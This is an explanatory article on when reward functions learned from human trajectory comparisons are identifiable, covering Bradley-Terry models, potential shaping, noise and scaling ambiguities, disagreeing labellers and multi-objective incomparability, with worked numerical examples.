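# Which reward functions can be told apart by comparing trajectories

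## What does it mean for a reward to be identifiable from comparisons?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a high numerical score. The designer of the task normally writes the scoring rule, or reward function. For many tasks nobody knows how to write a good one, so researchers often ask people to compare recorded behaviours and then fit a reward function to their answers. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) cites successes of this approach from robotics to large language models. However, many different reward functions can fit the same answers equally well, sometimes even with unlimited answers. A reward function is identifiable from comparisons to the extent that the answers rule out other reward functions.

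### States, rewards and trajectories

At each step, the environment is in a state s, such as the position of a delivery robot on a grid. The agent picks an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′. The dynamics are the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action. If the robot's wheels sometimes slip, the same action can lead to different next states. The reward function R(s,a,s′) assigns a number to each such step.

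A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state. An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory, which is a complete run of states and actions from a start state. A segment, which some papers call a "fragment", is a finite stretch of a trajectory and may begin in any state.

The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, in which each step of delay shrinks a reward by a factor γ, the discount rate:

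G = R(s₀,a₀,s₁) + γ·R(s₁,a₁,s₂) + γ²·R(s₂,a₂,s₃) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps later counts for 8.1. With γ = 1, there is no discounting and the return is a plain total. The same sum over a segment is its partial return. An optimal policy has the highest expected return, averaged over any randomness in the dynamics. Several policies can tie, so the literature usually refers to the set of optimal policies.

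### From answers to a reward function

The standard procedure goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. For each pair, they marked the better clip, marked the two as equally good, or reported that they could not compare them. The researchers discarded the pairs that contractors could not compare, and a neural network learned a reward function from the remaining answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm trained a policy to maximize the predicted reward, and the policy's new behaviour supplied the next clips.

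Judging a stretch of behaviour is easier than scoring each step. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) gives the example of driving, where annotators can focus on one manoeuvre, such as parking, without scoring every movement within it. Christiano and colleagues also found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. With about 700 comparisons, their method came close to the performance of reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks. With another 900, which took less than an hour of human time, they trained a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function.

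Getting from answers to numbers takes an assumption about how a person's choice depends on reward. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of analysing paired comparisons. For two behaviours A and B with scores G(A) and G(B),

P(A preferred to B) = exp(G(A)) / [exp(G(A)) + exp(G(B))]

Dividing the numerator and denominator by the numerator turns the right-hand side into 1 / (1 + exp(−[G(A) − G(B)])), the logistic function of the difference in score, so the probability depends only on that difference. A difference of 0 gives a 50% chance that the labeller prefers A, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues, who used undiscounted partial returns as scores, compare this to chess ratings, where the difference in Elo points between two players predicts how often one beats the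 other. Some papers call these Boltzmann comparisons and multiply the scores by β, which sets how sharply the labeller responds to a given difference.

The algorithm then fits the reward function by maximum likelihood, looking for the one that makes the recorded answers most probable. It does this by minimising a loss, the sum of −log P over all the answers. An answer with a 73% probability under the model adds 0.31 to the loss, and one with a 5% probability adds 3.0, so the least probable answers influence the fit most.

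### Two rewards that no answer can separate

A two-step path leads from a start state through a middle state to an end state. One reward function, R₁, gives 1 for the first step and 0 for the second, while another, R₂, gives 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Without discounting, the complete path has a return of 1 under both.

Suppose people compare this run with another complete run whose return is 0 under both reward functions. The Bradley-Terry model gives a 73% chance of preferring the two-step path under both R₁ and R₂, so the two functions make the answers equally likely, however many people respond. The same is true of (5, −4) and any other pair of numbers that sums to 1, so fitting to these answers can't distinguish between them. The pair the neural network learns depends on accidents of training, such as its starting weights.

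Shifting reward between steps in this way is the simplest case of potential shaping, which in effect adds reward when the agent enters a state and subtracts it when the agent leaves. The ambiguity would disappear if people could also judge the first step by itself. Discounting would not remove it. With γ = 0.9, the path has a return of 1 under R₁ and 0.9 under R₂, so people's answers could be used to distinguish those two, but infinitely many other pairs of rewards, such as (0.1, 1), would give the same return as (1, 0).

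Christiano and colleagues had already encountered a related problem. The two clips in each of their pairs were equally long, so adding the same constant to every reward raises both partial returns by the same amount and leaves the difference between them unchanged. They noted that the position of the rewards is "underdetermined" by the learning problem, and they normalized the learned rewards to have a mean of zero. This was sensible in their setting because they had also altered the tasks so that no episode could end early. The choice of constant matters much more when the agent can affect how long a run lasts.

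### When ambiguity is harmless

Whether it matters that R₁ and R₂ are indistinguishable depends on the intended use of the learned reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) formalises this dependence using two functions.

The first, f, stands for the data source. It takes a reward function and returns everything that unlimited data of that kind would reveal about it. For Bradley-Terry comparisons of trajectories, f(R) is the complete list of choice probabilities, one for each pair of trajectories. For noiseless comparisons, in which the labeller always picks the trajectory with the higher return, f(R) is only a ranking of the trajectories. If the true reward function is R₁, a reasonable learning algorithm with enough data will settle on some R₂ with f(R₂) = f(R₁), but the data cannot determine which one.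 The function f sorts all possible reward functions into groups that share the same value of f. Skalse and colleagues call this sorting the invariance partition of f.

The second function, g, stands for the application, meaning whatever someone wants to compute from the reward function. Often that is an optimal policy. Learning R₂ in place of R₁ does no damage if g(R₂) = g(R₁). The ambiguity of the data source is therefore harmless for the application exactly when

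f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), for all reward functions R₁ and R₂.

If the condition fails, at least one pair of reward functions gives different results in use even though the data cannot tell them apart.

The agent has no choices to make on the two-step path, so the condition holds trivially if g is "the best policy on this path". But a researcher may want to know whether the labeller cares about passing through the middle state or only about reaching the end. Then g is "the reward for the first step", the condition fails, and no number of answers from the labeller will determine g. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the same distinction for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations. A reward function that misdescribes the demonstrator's motives can be good enough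 for imitating the demonstrator, but not for understanding those motives.

The environment also affects f and g. Suppose an engineer adds an exit at the middle state that earns 0.5 under both reward functions. Under R₁ the second step is worth 0, so the best policy takes the exit. Under R₂ the second step is worth 1, so the best policy carries on. If R₂ is the true reward but the algorithm learned R₁, the agent leaves early and earns half of what it could have. The old comparisons are unchanged, but the ambiguity between R₁ and R₂, which was harmless on the original path, can now lead to a worse policy.

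The framework also orders data sources by ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues write f ≤ g, and say that f is "no more ambiguous than" g, when the implication above holds, whether g is an application or a second data source. Anything computed from an object is therefore at least as ambiguous as the object itself. For example, the choice probabilities determine which of two trajectories has the higher return, so the ranking cannot contain more information about the reward than the probabilities do. If an intermediate quantity is too ambiguous for some purpose, further processing cannot restore the lost information.

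Skalse and colleagues describe what remains unknown as a set of changes to the reward function. A data source identifies the reward up to a set of changes if two reward functions produce the same data exactly when some change in the set turns one into the other. Every change in the set must therefore leave the data the same, and every change outside it must alter the data. If the return of the two-step path is the only evidence, the set consists of all transfers of reward between the two steps.

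### A pass-or-fail definition

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses "identifiable" differently, as a property of a preference model. A preference model is a rule, such as Bradley-Terry on partial returns, that gives the probability of preferring one segment to another under a given reward function. Suppose the model labels every possible pair of n-step segments infinitely many times, in an environment with a given true reward function and discount rate. The model is identifiable if every combination of reward function and discount rate that minimises the loss on those labels has the same set of optimal policies as the true combination. This must hold for every environment, true reward function, true discount rate and segment length n.

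In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, this test takes g to be the set of optimal policies and requires the implication to hold everywhere. In one respect it is more lenient than the standard in econometrics, where the theory of identification developed. There, a quantity is identified only if different values of it imply different distributions of data (Lewbel, 2018, *The Identification Zoo*). R₁ and R₂ show that the reward is not identified by that standard, but under Knox and colleagues' test the pair does not count against a preference model as long as both rewards recommend the same behaviour.

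In another respect the test is strict, because a preference model fails if it fails in even one environment. Knox and colleagues give the example of a grid world where the agent receives a reward of -1 for every step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every reward makes this +1 per step. The change doesn't affect comparisons of equally long segments by partial return, but the optimal policy now avoids the goal forever. The partial return model therefore fails the test, while a model they propose, in which people judge the quality of the decisions in a segment, passes it.

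If all of a practitioner's runs have the same length, the constant in that example causes no problem, because it adds the same amount to every return. The label "not identifiable" doesn't convey this, but the framework of Skalse and colleagues lets the practitioner check the condition in a particular environment. The corresponding weakness is that their results take the environment and the discount rate as given, whereas Knox and colleagues treat the discount rate as another unknown to be inferred from the answers. Knox and colleagues also let labellers compare segments of unequal length, which would expose the added constant, because an extra 2 per step raises the return of a three-step segment by 6 and that of a one-step segment by only 2. These differences in set-up explain much of the apparent disagreement between the two papers over whether partial-return comparisons identify the reward.

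### Unlimited data and actual data

Both definitions assume unlimited data in order to separate two kinds of ignorance. *A general theory of identification* (2020) recounts that the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who coined the term "identifiability" in 1949, asked for a "clear separation" between errors that come from finite samples and limits that would remain even with infinitely many observations. Lewbel says that identification logically comes before estimation. If unlimited data could not determine a quantity, no estimation method can be relied on to converge to it as the sample grows.

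The two-step path illustrates both problems. Suppose 100 people compare it with the run whose return is 0. The true gap in return is 1, and their answers estimate it with a standard error of about 0.23. With 10,000 people, the standard error falls to about 0.023. Neither set of answers gives any estimate of how the return divides between the two steps, so buying more labels of the same kind only makes the estimate of the gap more precise.

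Skalse and colleagues' results apply only in the limit of infinite data, and they leave open how much information about the reward a data set of a given size contains. A proof that comparisons identify a reward up to harmless changes is therefore of limited use to someone with a few thousand labels.

Their results also assume that people answer as the model predicts. If people don't, more data can make matters worse by giving a precise estimate of the wrong reward function. Skalse and Abate think it is unrealistic to expect any model of human behaviour to be entirely free of such errors. For example, under the Bradley-Terry model the chance of a mistaken answer shrinks towards zero as the gap in score grows, but real labellers make mistakes at a fairly steady rate however obvious the right answer is. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues accounted for this by assuming a 10% chance that the labeller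 answers at random.

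## Which different rewards give the same comparisons of full trajectories?

On the two-step path, moving reward from one step to the other left the return unchanged, so comparing complete runs could not reveal the move. In a larger environment, many routes can pass through the same state, and a change that balances out on one route may not balance out on another. Skalse and colleagues identified exactly which changes balance out on every route. Apart from changes to steps that no run contains, they are all cases of potential shaping.

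Their results concern full trajectories in environments with finitely many states and a discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. Formally, every trajectory goes on forever. A task that ends has a terminal state, which the agent never leaves and where every further reward is 0.

### How the added rewards cancel

Potential shaping starts from a function Φ, called the potential, that assigns a number to each state and is zero at terminal states. The new reward is

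R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over the first three steps of a run, the added terms come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The first step adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second step adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it. After three steps only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) remains, and after n steps the remainder is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). This is a telescoping sum, in which the intermediate terms cancel.

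On a full trajectory the far end disappears too. If the run reaches a terminal state, Φ is zero there. If the run never ends, γⁿ shrinks towards zero while Φ(sₙ) stays within fixed limits, since there are only finitely many states. So for every full trajectory

G′ = G − Φ(s₀)

Skalse and Abate suggest thinking of Φ(s) as "credit" that shaping assigns to state s, so that any run starting in s loses Φ(s) in total. It makes no difference which way the agent goes, how long it takes or how lucky it is. All runs from the same start state shift by the same amount, so the gap between any two of them stays the same, and so does the Bradley-Terry probability of preferring one to the other. (This is also why shaping never changes the optimal policies, as Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999.)

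### A task with two routes

An agent starts by going left to A or right to B. From either place, one more step leads to the end. The true reward is 0 for the first step on both routes, then 1 for the step from A or 2 for the step from B. With γ = 0.9, the left route has a return of 0.9 and the right route 1.8.

Now apply shaping with Φ(A) = 10 and Φ(B) = −5, and with Φ zero at the start and the end.

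| Step | True reward | Added by shaping | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start → A | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 |
| A → end | 1 | −10 | −9 |
| Start → B | 0 | 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5 | −4.5 |
| B → end | 2 | +5 | 7 |

The left route now returns 9 + 0.9 × (−9) = 0.9, and the right route returns −4.5 + 0.9 × 7 = 1.8. Both returns are the same as before, so a Bradley-Terry labeller prefers the right route 71% of the time under either reward function.

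On the left, shaping adds 9 to the agent's reward on the way to A and subtracts 10 one step later. At a discount rate of 0.9, that 10 is worth 9 at the start, so the two changes cancel. On the right, shaping subtracts 4.5 and then adds 5, and these changes also cancel after discounting.

### Why nothing else cancels

So far this shows only that shaping is undetectable. Skalse and colleagues give a short proof that any change to the rewards that preserves every gap in return is a case of shaping.

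Let D be a trajectory's return under R₂ minus its return under R₁. Suppose that D equals the same constant c for every trajectory that can occur from a start state.

Take any state s that the agent can reach, and some opening stretch of n steps that leads there from a start state. Follow it with any possible continuation from s. The return of the whole run is the partial return of the opening plus γⁿ times the return of the continuation. This holds under both reward functions, so

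c = D(opening) + γⁿ · D(continuation)

and therefore

D(continuation) = [c − D(opening)] / γⁿ

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the continuation, so the two reward functions differ by the same amount over the rest of the run whatever the agent does after reaching s. The left-hand side doesn't depend on the opening, so how the agent reached s doesn't affect this difference either. The difference therefore depends only on s, and we can call it −Φ(s).

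Now consider a single step from s to s′ followed by any continuation from s′. The return from s is the reward for this step plus γ times the return from s′. Subtracting the R₁ version of this equation from the R₂ version gives

−Φ(s) = ΔR(s,a,s′) − γΦ(s′)

where ΔR is the difference R₂ − R₁ for that step. Rearranged, this is

ΔR(s,a,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

which is potential shaping. The potential also behaves correctly at both ends of a run. No reward arrives after a terminal state, so the disagreement there is 0. At a start state the "rest of the run" is the whole run, so the disagreement is c and Φ equals −c at every start state.

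The same steps recover the potential in the two-route task from the two sets of rewards. From A, the rest of the run is worth 1 under the true reward and −9 under the new one. The new value minus the true value is −10, so Φ(A) = 10. From B, the rest of the run is worth 2 under the true reward and 7 under the new one. The difference is 5, so Φ(B) = −5.

This argument considers one run at a time, so it depends on which runs the dynamics allow but not on how probable those runs are.

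### What returns and comparisons determine

The two theorems that follow assume unlimited data about every trajectory that can occur from a start state. A transition is "unreachable" if it appears in none of those trajectories.

**Theorem 3.7.** The returns of all these trajectories determine the reward function up to potential shaping with Φ = 0 at every start state, and arbitrary changes to the rewards of unreachable transitions.

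**Theorem 3.9.** The Bradley-Terry probabilities for all pairs of these trajectories determine the reward function up to potential shaping where Φ has the same value at every start state, and arbitrary changes to the rewards of unreachable transitions.

The first is the case c = 0 of the argument above. For the second, Skalse and colleagues work backwards from the choice probabilities. If a labeller prefers one trajectory to another with probability P, the gap between their returns is log[P/(1 − P)], divided by the labeller's sensitivity to differences, β, if β is known and not 1. With β = 1, a 71.1% preference for the right route gives a gap of log(0.711/0.289), which is 0.9. Comparing every trajectory with a single reference trajectory gives all the returns relative to the reference. The reference's own return remains unknown, so the constant k does too. The calculation requires the labeller's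 errors to have exactly the Bradley-Terry form, because a ranking alone would not give the size of any gap.

The two-route task has four unknown rewards. Observing both returns gives two equations, which leaves two free numbers, Φ(A) and Φ(B). Comparing the routes gives only one equation, that the right route's return is 0.9 higher, which leaves Φ(start) free as well. For example, setting Φ(start) = 1 subtracts 1 from the reward for the first step of each route and changes the returns to −0.1 and 0.8. Someone who could see the returns would notice the change, but the gap is still 0.9, so the labeller's answers stay the same.

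Potential shaping generally contributes about one free number per state. Skalse (2025) shows in his doctoral thesis that the possible shaping terms form a linear space with as many dimensions as there are states, before any conditions on start and terminal states. A grid world with 10,000 squares therefore has roughly 10,000 numbers that comparisons from a single start square can't determine.

Comparisons between runs with different start states can rule out some shaped rewards. Suppose that some runs begin at A. Under the true reward, such a run returns 1, which is 0.8 less than the right route from the original start, so the labeller prefers the right route 69% of the time. Under the shaped reward, the run from A returns −9 and the gap is 10.8, so the labeller should almost never choose the run from A. The labeller's answers would rule out the shaped reward, because Φ is 10 at A and 0 at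 the original start. But in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people compare clips that share a start location, a goal and a layout of obstacles. If all comparisons of full runs were like this, Φ could take a different value at each start without changing the answers.

Labellers don't have to compare every pair, however. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), which combines answers from several experts of unknown reliability, treats trajectories as points and draws a line between any two that an expert has compared. If the lines connect all the points, the differences in score along a path from a reference trajectory to any other add up to the difference between those two. The comparisons then determine the scores except for an added constant and, because the experts' reliability is unknown, the overall scale. This result applies to each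 trajectory's total score, and dividing that score among the steps also introduces the shaping ambiguity.

Restricting what the reward may depend on can also reduce the ambiguity. If the reward could depend only on the state the agent is leaving, both first steps in the two-route task would earn the same reward. The values 9 and −4.5 would then be impossible, and Φ(A) would have to equal Φ(B). Skalse and colleagues point out that such restrictions usually limit shaping without eliminating it, and are justified only if the person's actual preferences have the restricted form.

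Both theorems assume that the labeller has a single return in mind. Drago and colleagues consider labellers who care about several things, such as speed and safety in driving, and who may answer that two trajectories are incomparable. In their model, each trajectory has one score per objective, and the probabilities of the possible answers depend only on the sum of the differences between the two trajectories' scores and on how spread out those differences are. With two objectives, swapping the speed and safety scores on every trajectory therefore leaves all the answers unchanged. With three or more, infinitely many ways of blending the objectives leave the answers unchanged. Allowing labellers to answer that two trajectories are incomparable therefore provides information about trade-offs, but it also introduces ambiguities that a single-score model doesn't have.

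### Steps that no run contains

Suppose the two-route task also has a room C with a door to the end but no door leading in. An agent in C could step to the end, but no run from the start includes that step, so its reward could be 5 or −1,000 without affecting any return. The same is true of a step from A straight to B, which the dynamics rule out. Skalse and colleagues call this freedom a "mask" of those transitions.

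A neural network trained on the comparisons will still output a number for the step out of C, but that number is an accident of training and doesn't reflect anyone's opinion of C. It does no harm as long as C stays closed.

Real data sets leave the rewards of many more steps unconstrained than the theorems allow for. The theorems count a transition as reachable if any sequence of actions could lead to it, however unlikely, and they assume that labellers have judged trajectories containing it. In the procedure of Christiano and colleagues, the clips come from the policy in training. If that policy never goes right, labellers never judge that route, and the rewards along it are as unconstrained as those in C. More exploration could produce runs along that route, but not through C.

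### What the reward for a single step means

Under the true reward, the first step is worth nothing on either route, and the route through B is better. The largest reward in the table, 9, is on the worse route. An engineer who inspected the shaped reward might well wrongly conclude that people want the agent to visit A, dislike it when the agent leaves A, and would rather it kept away from B.

Reward functions that assign 9, the true value of 0, or any other number to the step from the start to A can fit all the answers equally well. For any number x, setting Φ(A) = x/0.9 produces one that assigns x to that step. Even unlimited comparisons of the two routes therefore provide no information about the reward for that step alone, including whether it is positive or negative. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling* makes the general point that comparisons "do not uniquely identify the per-step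 reward function", and its method also has people label the reasons for their choices.

Comparisons do constrain how the rewards for alternatives at the same state can differ. If A had a second exit to the end, worth 3, shaping would change the rewards for both exits by −Φ(A), so every reward function that fits the comparisons would rate the second exit exactly 2 higher than the first. When the alternatives lead to different states, comparisons fix only the difference in total reward, counting each step and everything that follows it. We can therefore learn which of two continuations people prefer and by how much, but not how much of that preference belongs to the first step.

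This ambiguity differs from the more familiar problem of credit assignment, which is working out which steps were responsible for a good or bad total. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) relies on comparisons of full trajectories even though they make credit assignment harder. More data can remove some of that difficulty, because a learner that sees many runs pass through the same states in different combinations can work out which continuations are better. But no amount of such data can show which division of reward among the steps is correct when the candidates differ only by shaping, since each run's return is the same under all of them, up to a constant shared by all runs.

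One way to make a reward easier to interpret is to look for the simplest reward equivalent to it. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, tried this on a 10 × 10 grid with a reward of 1 at a goal square and 0 everywhere else. They shaped this reward with several potentials, including one based on distance from the goal and one chosen at random, which made it much harder to understand when plotted. They then searched over Φ for an equivalent reward that was either as close to zero as possible or changed as little as possible from one step to the next. The search reliably recovered something close to the original reward.

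Simplicity is a convention, so the simplest reward may not be the one the person had in mind. In the two-route task, the true rewards add up to 3, but some equivalent rewards have a total size of only 0.9, the smallest possible. One gives 0.9 for the first step to the right and 0 for everything else. It fits the comparisons perfectly, but it puts the right route's advantage on the wrong step and makes the left route look worthless. The smoothest equivalent rewards would give the same reward to both steps of a route, which is also wrong. Jenner and Gleave recommend using several measures of simplicity and showing the user all the results, which seems wise because the labeller's answers can't be used to choose between them.

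Simplification worked less well on learned rewards. Jenner and Gleave trained reward models on simulated comparisons in the same kind of grid, and even after simplification the rewards looked very noisy, with the goal only somewhat easier to see. If the models had learned only a shaped version of the true reward, some choice of Φ would have removed the noise, so Jenner and Gleave concluded that the models also contained real errors. An engineer therefore can't tell from a single step whether a strange value there is harmless shaping or a mistake.

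## What does noise in the answers reveal?

A learner can work out the gap between two returns from a preference rate only because Bradley-Terry labellers make mistakes more often when the returns are closer.

If three trajectories have returns of 0, 1 and 3, and the noise parameter β is 1, a Bradley-Terry labeller prefers the second to the first about 73% of the time, the third to the second about 88% of the time, and the third to the first about 95% of the time. The learner can recover the gaps in return of 1, 2 and 3 from these rates. A noiseless labeller would give the same answers if the returns were 0, 1 and 100, so its answers can't show whether the best trajectory is slightly or vastly better than the next one. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues rank noisy Bradley-Terry comparisons as less ambiguous than noiseless ones.

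This advantage fades when the gaps are large. At a gap of 10, a Bradley-Terry labeller makes a mistake about once in 22,000 answers. A few thousand answers would probably contain no mistakes, so a learner could tell only that the gap is large. If other trajectories have returns in between, the learner can measure the smaller gaps and add them up.

### An unknown noise level

The choice probabilities depend only on β multiplied by the gap in return, so returns of 0, 1 and 3 with β = 1 give the same probabilities as returns of 0, 2 and 6 with β = 0.5. If β is unknown, comparisons therefore determine the reward only up to positive scaling, shaping, and changes to the reward on unreachable steps, the last two of which the previous section covered. Comparisons still determine the ratio between gaps. In this example the second gap is twice the first, which rules out returns of 0, 1 and 100.

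Positive scaling doesn't change which policies are optimal, so this ambiguity is harmless if the only aim is to find the best policy for the learned reward. It matters if an engineer combines the learned reward with a term in its own units, such as a penalty for energy use, because doubling the reward halves the penalty's relative weight. It also matters when comparing people, because someone who gives very consistent answers may have strong preferences or may just be paying close attention, and the answers are the same in both cases.

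### What a ranking determines

Even noiseless answers can reveal something about size if the labeller compares segments. Skalse and colleagues show that how much they reveal depends on the environment.

**Theorem 3.10.** Noiseless comparisons of all possible segments never detect positive scaling or changes to the rewards of impossible transitions. They always detect any other change that alters the order of the individual rewards or does not map zero to zero. Each of these limits is attained in some environments.

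The second part holds because a segment can be a single step, so the labeller ranks the rewards of individual steps. Comparing a step with an empty segment, which has a return of 0, shows whether the step's reward is positive, negative or zero.

An order can reveal size. Suppose an environment has one state and two actions, where action a earns 1 and action b earns 1.9. With γ = 0.9, doing a twice earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, so the labeller is indifferent between that and doing b once. Any other reward function that fits this answer must also make b worth 1.9 times as much as a, so it can differ only by positive scaling. Without an exact tie, the labeller's answers still limit the ratio between the two rewards. If b earned 3, the labeller would prefer b to three repetitions of a, which earn 2.71, but would prefer four repetitions of a, which earn 3.44, to b. Similarly, a balance shows only which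 pan is heavier, but someone with enough identical small weights can use it to weigh things.

Suppose the start state has three exits, with rewards 0, 1 and 3, and each leads straight to the end. The agent can take only one exit, so no segment combines two of the rewards. Changing the 3 to 100 doesn't affect any noiseless answer, and neither does any other change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps the 0 at 0.

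Comparisons of full trajectories reveal less, because the labeller can no longer judge a single step by itself.

**Theorem 3.11.** Noiseless comparisons of all full trajectories from the start states cannot distinguish reward functions that differ only by positive scaling, changes to the rewards of unreachable transitions, or potential shaping with a potential function Φ that has the same value at every start state.

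This theorem gives only a minimum for the ambiguity, which can be larger, as the task with three exits shows. Returns of 0, 1 and 3 give the same ranking as returns of 0, 1 and 100, but neither shaping nor scaling can turn the first set into the second, because shaping of this kind subtracts the same constant from every return and scaling multiplies every gap by the same number. In 2023, Skalse and colleagues left open exactly which changes are undetectable. Not knowing the size of the gaps matters most when actions have random outcomes and the agent has to weigh a large gain against a likely one.

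### When the assumed noise curve is wrong

All this information about size depends on the assumed logistic curve. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their results for noisy comparisons "rely very heavily on the precise structure of the decision noise". If a labeller picks the worse trajectory 10% of the time regardless of the gap, these errors provide no information about size.

People's mistakes could combine both patterns. Suppose a labeller picks at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, and otherwise follows the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1. An analyst who applies the plain Bradley-Terry formula without accounting for the random answers gets the following results.

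| True gap in return | Rate of picking the better trajectory | Gap the analyst infers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 84% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 91% | 2.3 |
| 100 | 95% | 2.9 |

The order is right, but the analyst would think a gap of 100 is only about three times as large as a gap of 1.

The data can sometimes show the error. If the returns are 0, 1 and 3, the inferred gaps from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 3 add up to 2.6, while comparing 0 and 3 directly gives a gap of 2.3. Under the correct curve, these figures would agree. Detecting the difference reliably would take more than a thousand answers for each pair, and few data sets repeat comparisons that often.

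Even if the curve relating return gaps to preference rates is unknown, the majority answer gives the correct order as long as the better trajectory wins more than half the time. If the same rising curve also applies to every pair, a higher preference rate means a larger gap. Rates of 73% and 88% would then show that the second gap is larger than the first, but not that it is twice as large. This comparison of gaps fails if the labeller's error rate depends on something besides return. For example, people may make more mistakes on cluttered clips, and a fitted Bradley-Terry model would then underestimate the gaps between those clips.

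### When labellers disagree

A data set usually combines answers from many people, who may want different things. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) ask whether such answers reveal the population's average utility, where utility is the score a person gives to an option. They show that the standard Bradley-Terry fit can get even the order of the options by average utility wrong.

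In a version of their example, 70% of people think trajectory A's reward is 1 higher than trajectory B's, and 30% think it is 10 lower. On average, A's reward is 2.3 lower. The first group picks A 73% of the time and the second almost never does, so A is picked in 51% of the answers overall. The standard fit therefore gives A a reward about 0.05 higher than B's. If the minority thought A's reward was 1,000 lower, the answers would hardly change.

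If each answer comes from a different anonymous person, no other way of fitting the answers can solve the problem, because a population in which everyone thinks A is 0.05 better would also choose A 51% of the time. Tracking individuals would reveal the two groups, but not which trajectory is better on average. Aouad and colleagues assume that everyone has the same noise level, but if the minority answers so consistently because they are ten times less noisy, their true gap is only 1, and A is better on average by 0.4. The same ambiguity between noise and scale here affects which trajectory is better.

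Aouad and colleagues also find that the standard fit gives people with the strongest preferences the least influence relative to a true average. They assume that utilities are weighted sums of known features and that feature differences between the options are normally distributed. The fitted weights are then proportional to an average over people in which each person counts according to the variance of their answers. That variance is 0.25 on a pair where someone is evenly split and about 0.05 where someone picks the same option 95% of the time.

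Their remedy, the sign estimator, uses only the direction of each answer. The standard fit minimises the sum of −log P, while the sign estimator picks the utility function whose ranking agrees with the most answers. This recovers the order of the average utilities if people's deviations from the average are symmetric, meaning that any pattern of deviations is as common as its mirror image. When two options have the same average utility, the deviations in each direction cancel and the population splits evenly. Raising one option's average utility pushes its share above half. The noise curve doesn't have to be logistic, as long as it rises with the gap and treats the two options symmetrically. The symmetry condition on people's deviations fails in the example with the 70% and 30% groups, and the sign estimator would also choose A there.

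Recovering the order can be enough to recover relative sizes too. If utility is a weighted sum of features and the pairs vary enough, Aouad and colleagues prove that the sign estimator finds the average weights up to positive scaling. The information comes from near-ties. For example, a population split between a slightly faster drive and a slightly safer one reveals the exchange rate between speed and safety.

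Learning is slower with the new loss. The guaranteed bound on the error shrinks in proportion to the inverse cube root of the number of answers, so halving the bound takes about eight times as many answers. The loss is also hard to minimise exactly, so Aouad and colleagues use a smooth approximation in practice.

Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated personas, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. The language model GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one chatbot response to another. The researchers fitted a utility function to each persona's probabilities and treated the average as the truth. With 200,000 training answers, the angle between the learned and true average weights was 63° with the standard fit and 41° with the sign estimator. The share of pairs that the learned utility ranked wrongly fell from 12–13%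 to about 8%. The personas did not satisfy the symmetry condition, so the method seems to tolerate some violation of it. But 41° is still a large error, and the experiment did not use answers from real labellers.

Hiring more labellers doesn't remove errors that they share. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that receives answers from M sources in each of K rounds. Each source's preference probabilities can differ from an ideal labeller's by a total of up to ω over all the rounds. The paper proves that, ignoring constants and logarithms, no algorithm can guarantee a total loss in performance below the larger of √(K/M) and ω. With 10,000 rounds, going from 4 sources to 100 reduces √(K/M) from 50 to 10, but if ω is 50, this lower bound stays at 50.

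### When labellers cannot choose

A single person can also have conflicting aims, so Drago and colleagues let labellers answer "incomparable" as well as "first is better", "second is better" or "equally good".

Their model compares two trajectories on each of d objectives, which gives a list of d differences. Each answer has a strength, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that strength:

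- first is better: half the sum of the differences
- second is better: minus half the sum
- equally good: a constant
- incomparable: another constant, plus κ√d times the standard deviation of the differences

The number κ sets how sensitive the labeller is to conflict between objectives. In one example, κ is 0.5 and the constants are 1 for "equally good" and 0 for "incomparable". If the first trajectory is 2 better on both speed and safety, the labeller prefers it 66% of the time and answers "incomparable" 9% of the time. If it is 2 better on speed but 2 worse on safety, the labeller answers "incomparable" 47% of the time.

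Theorem 3.5 of Drago and colleagues describes which changes leave all four probabilities the same. They assume that the scores are weighted sums of known features and that the comparisons are sufficiently varied. The answers then determine how trajectories differ in total score across the objectives, but only partly determine how that total divides among them. Doubling the disagreement between objectives while halving κ leaves the probabilities the same, just as doubling the reward while halving β does in the Bradley-Terry model. The only other ambiguities are the swapping and blending of objectives described earlier. The undetectable blends are the rotations and reflections of the scores that preserve their sum and spread.

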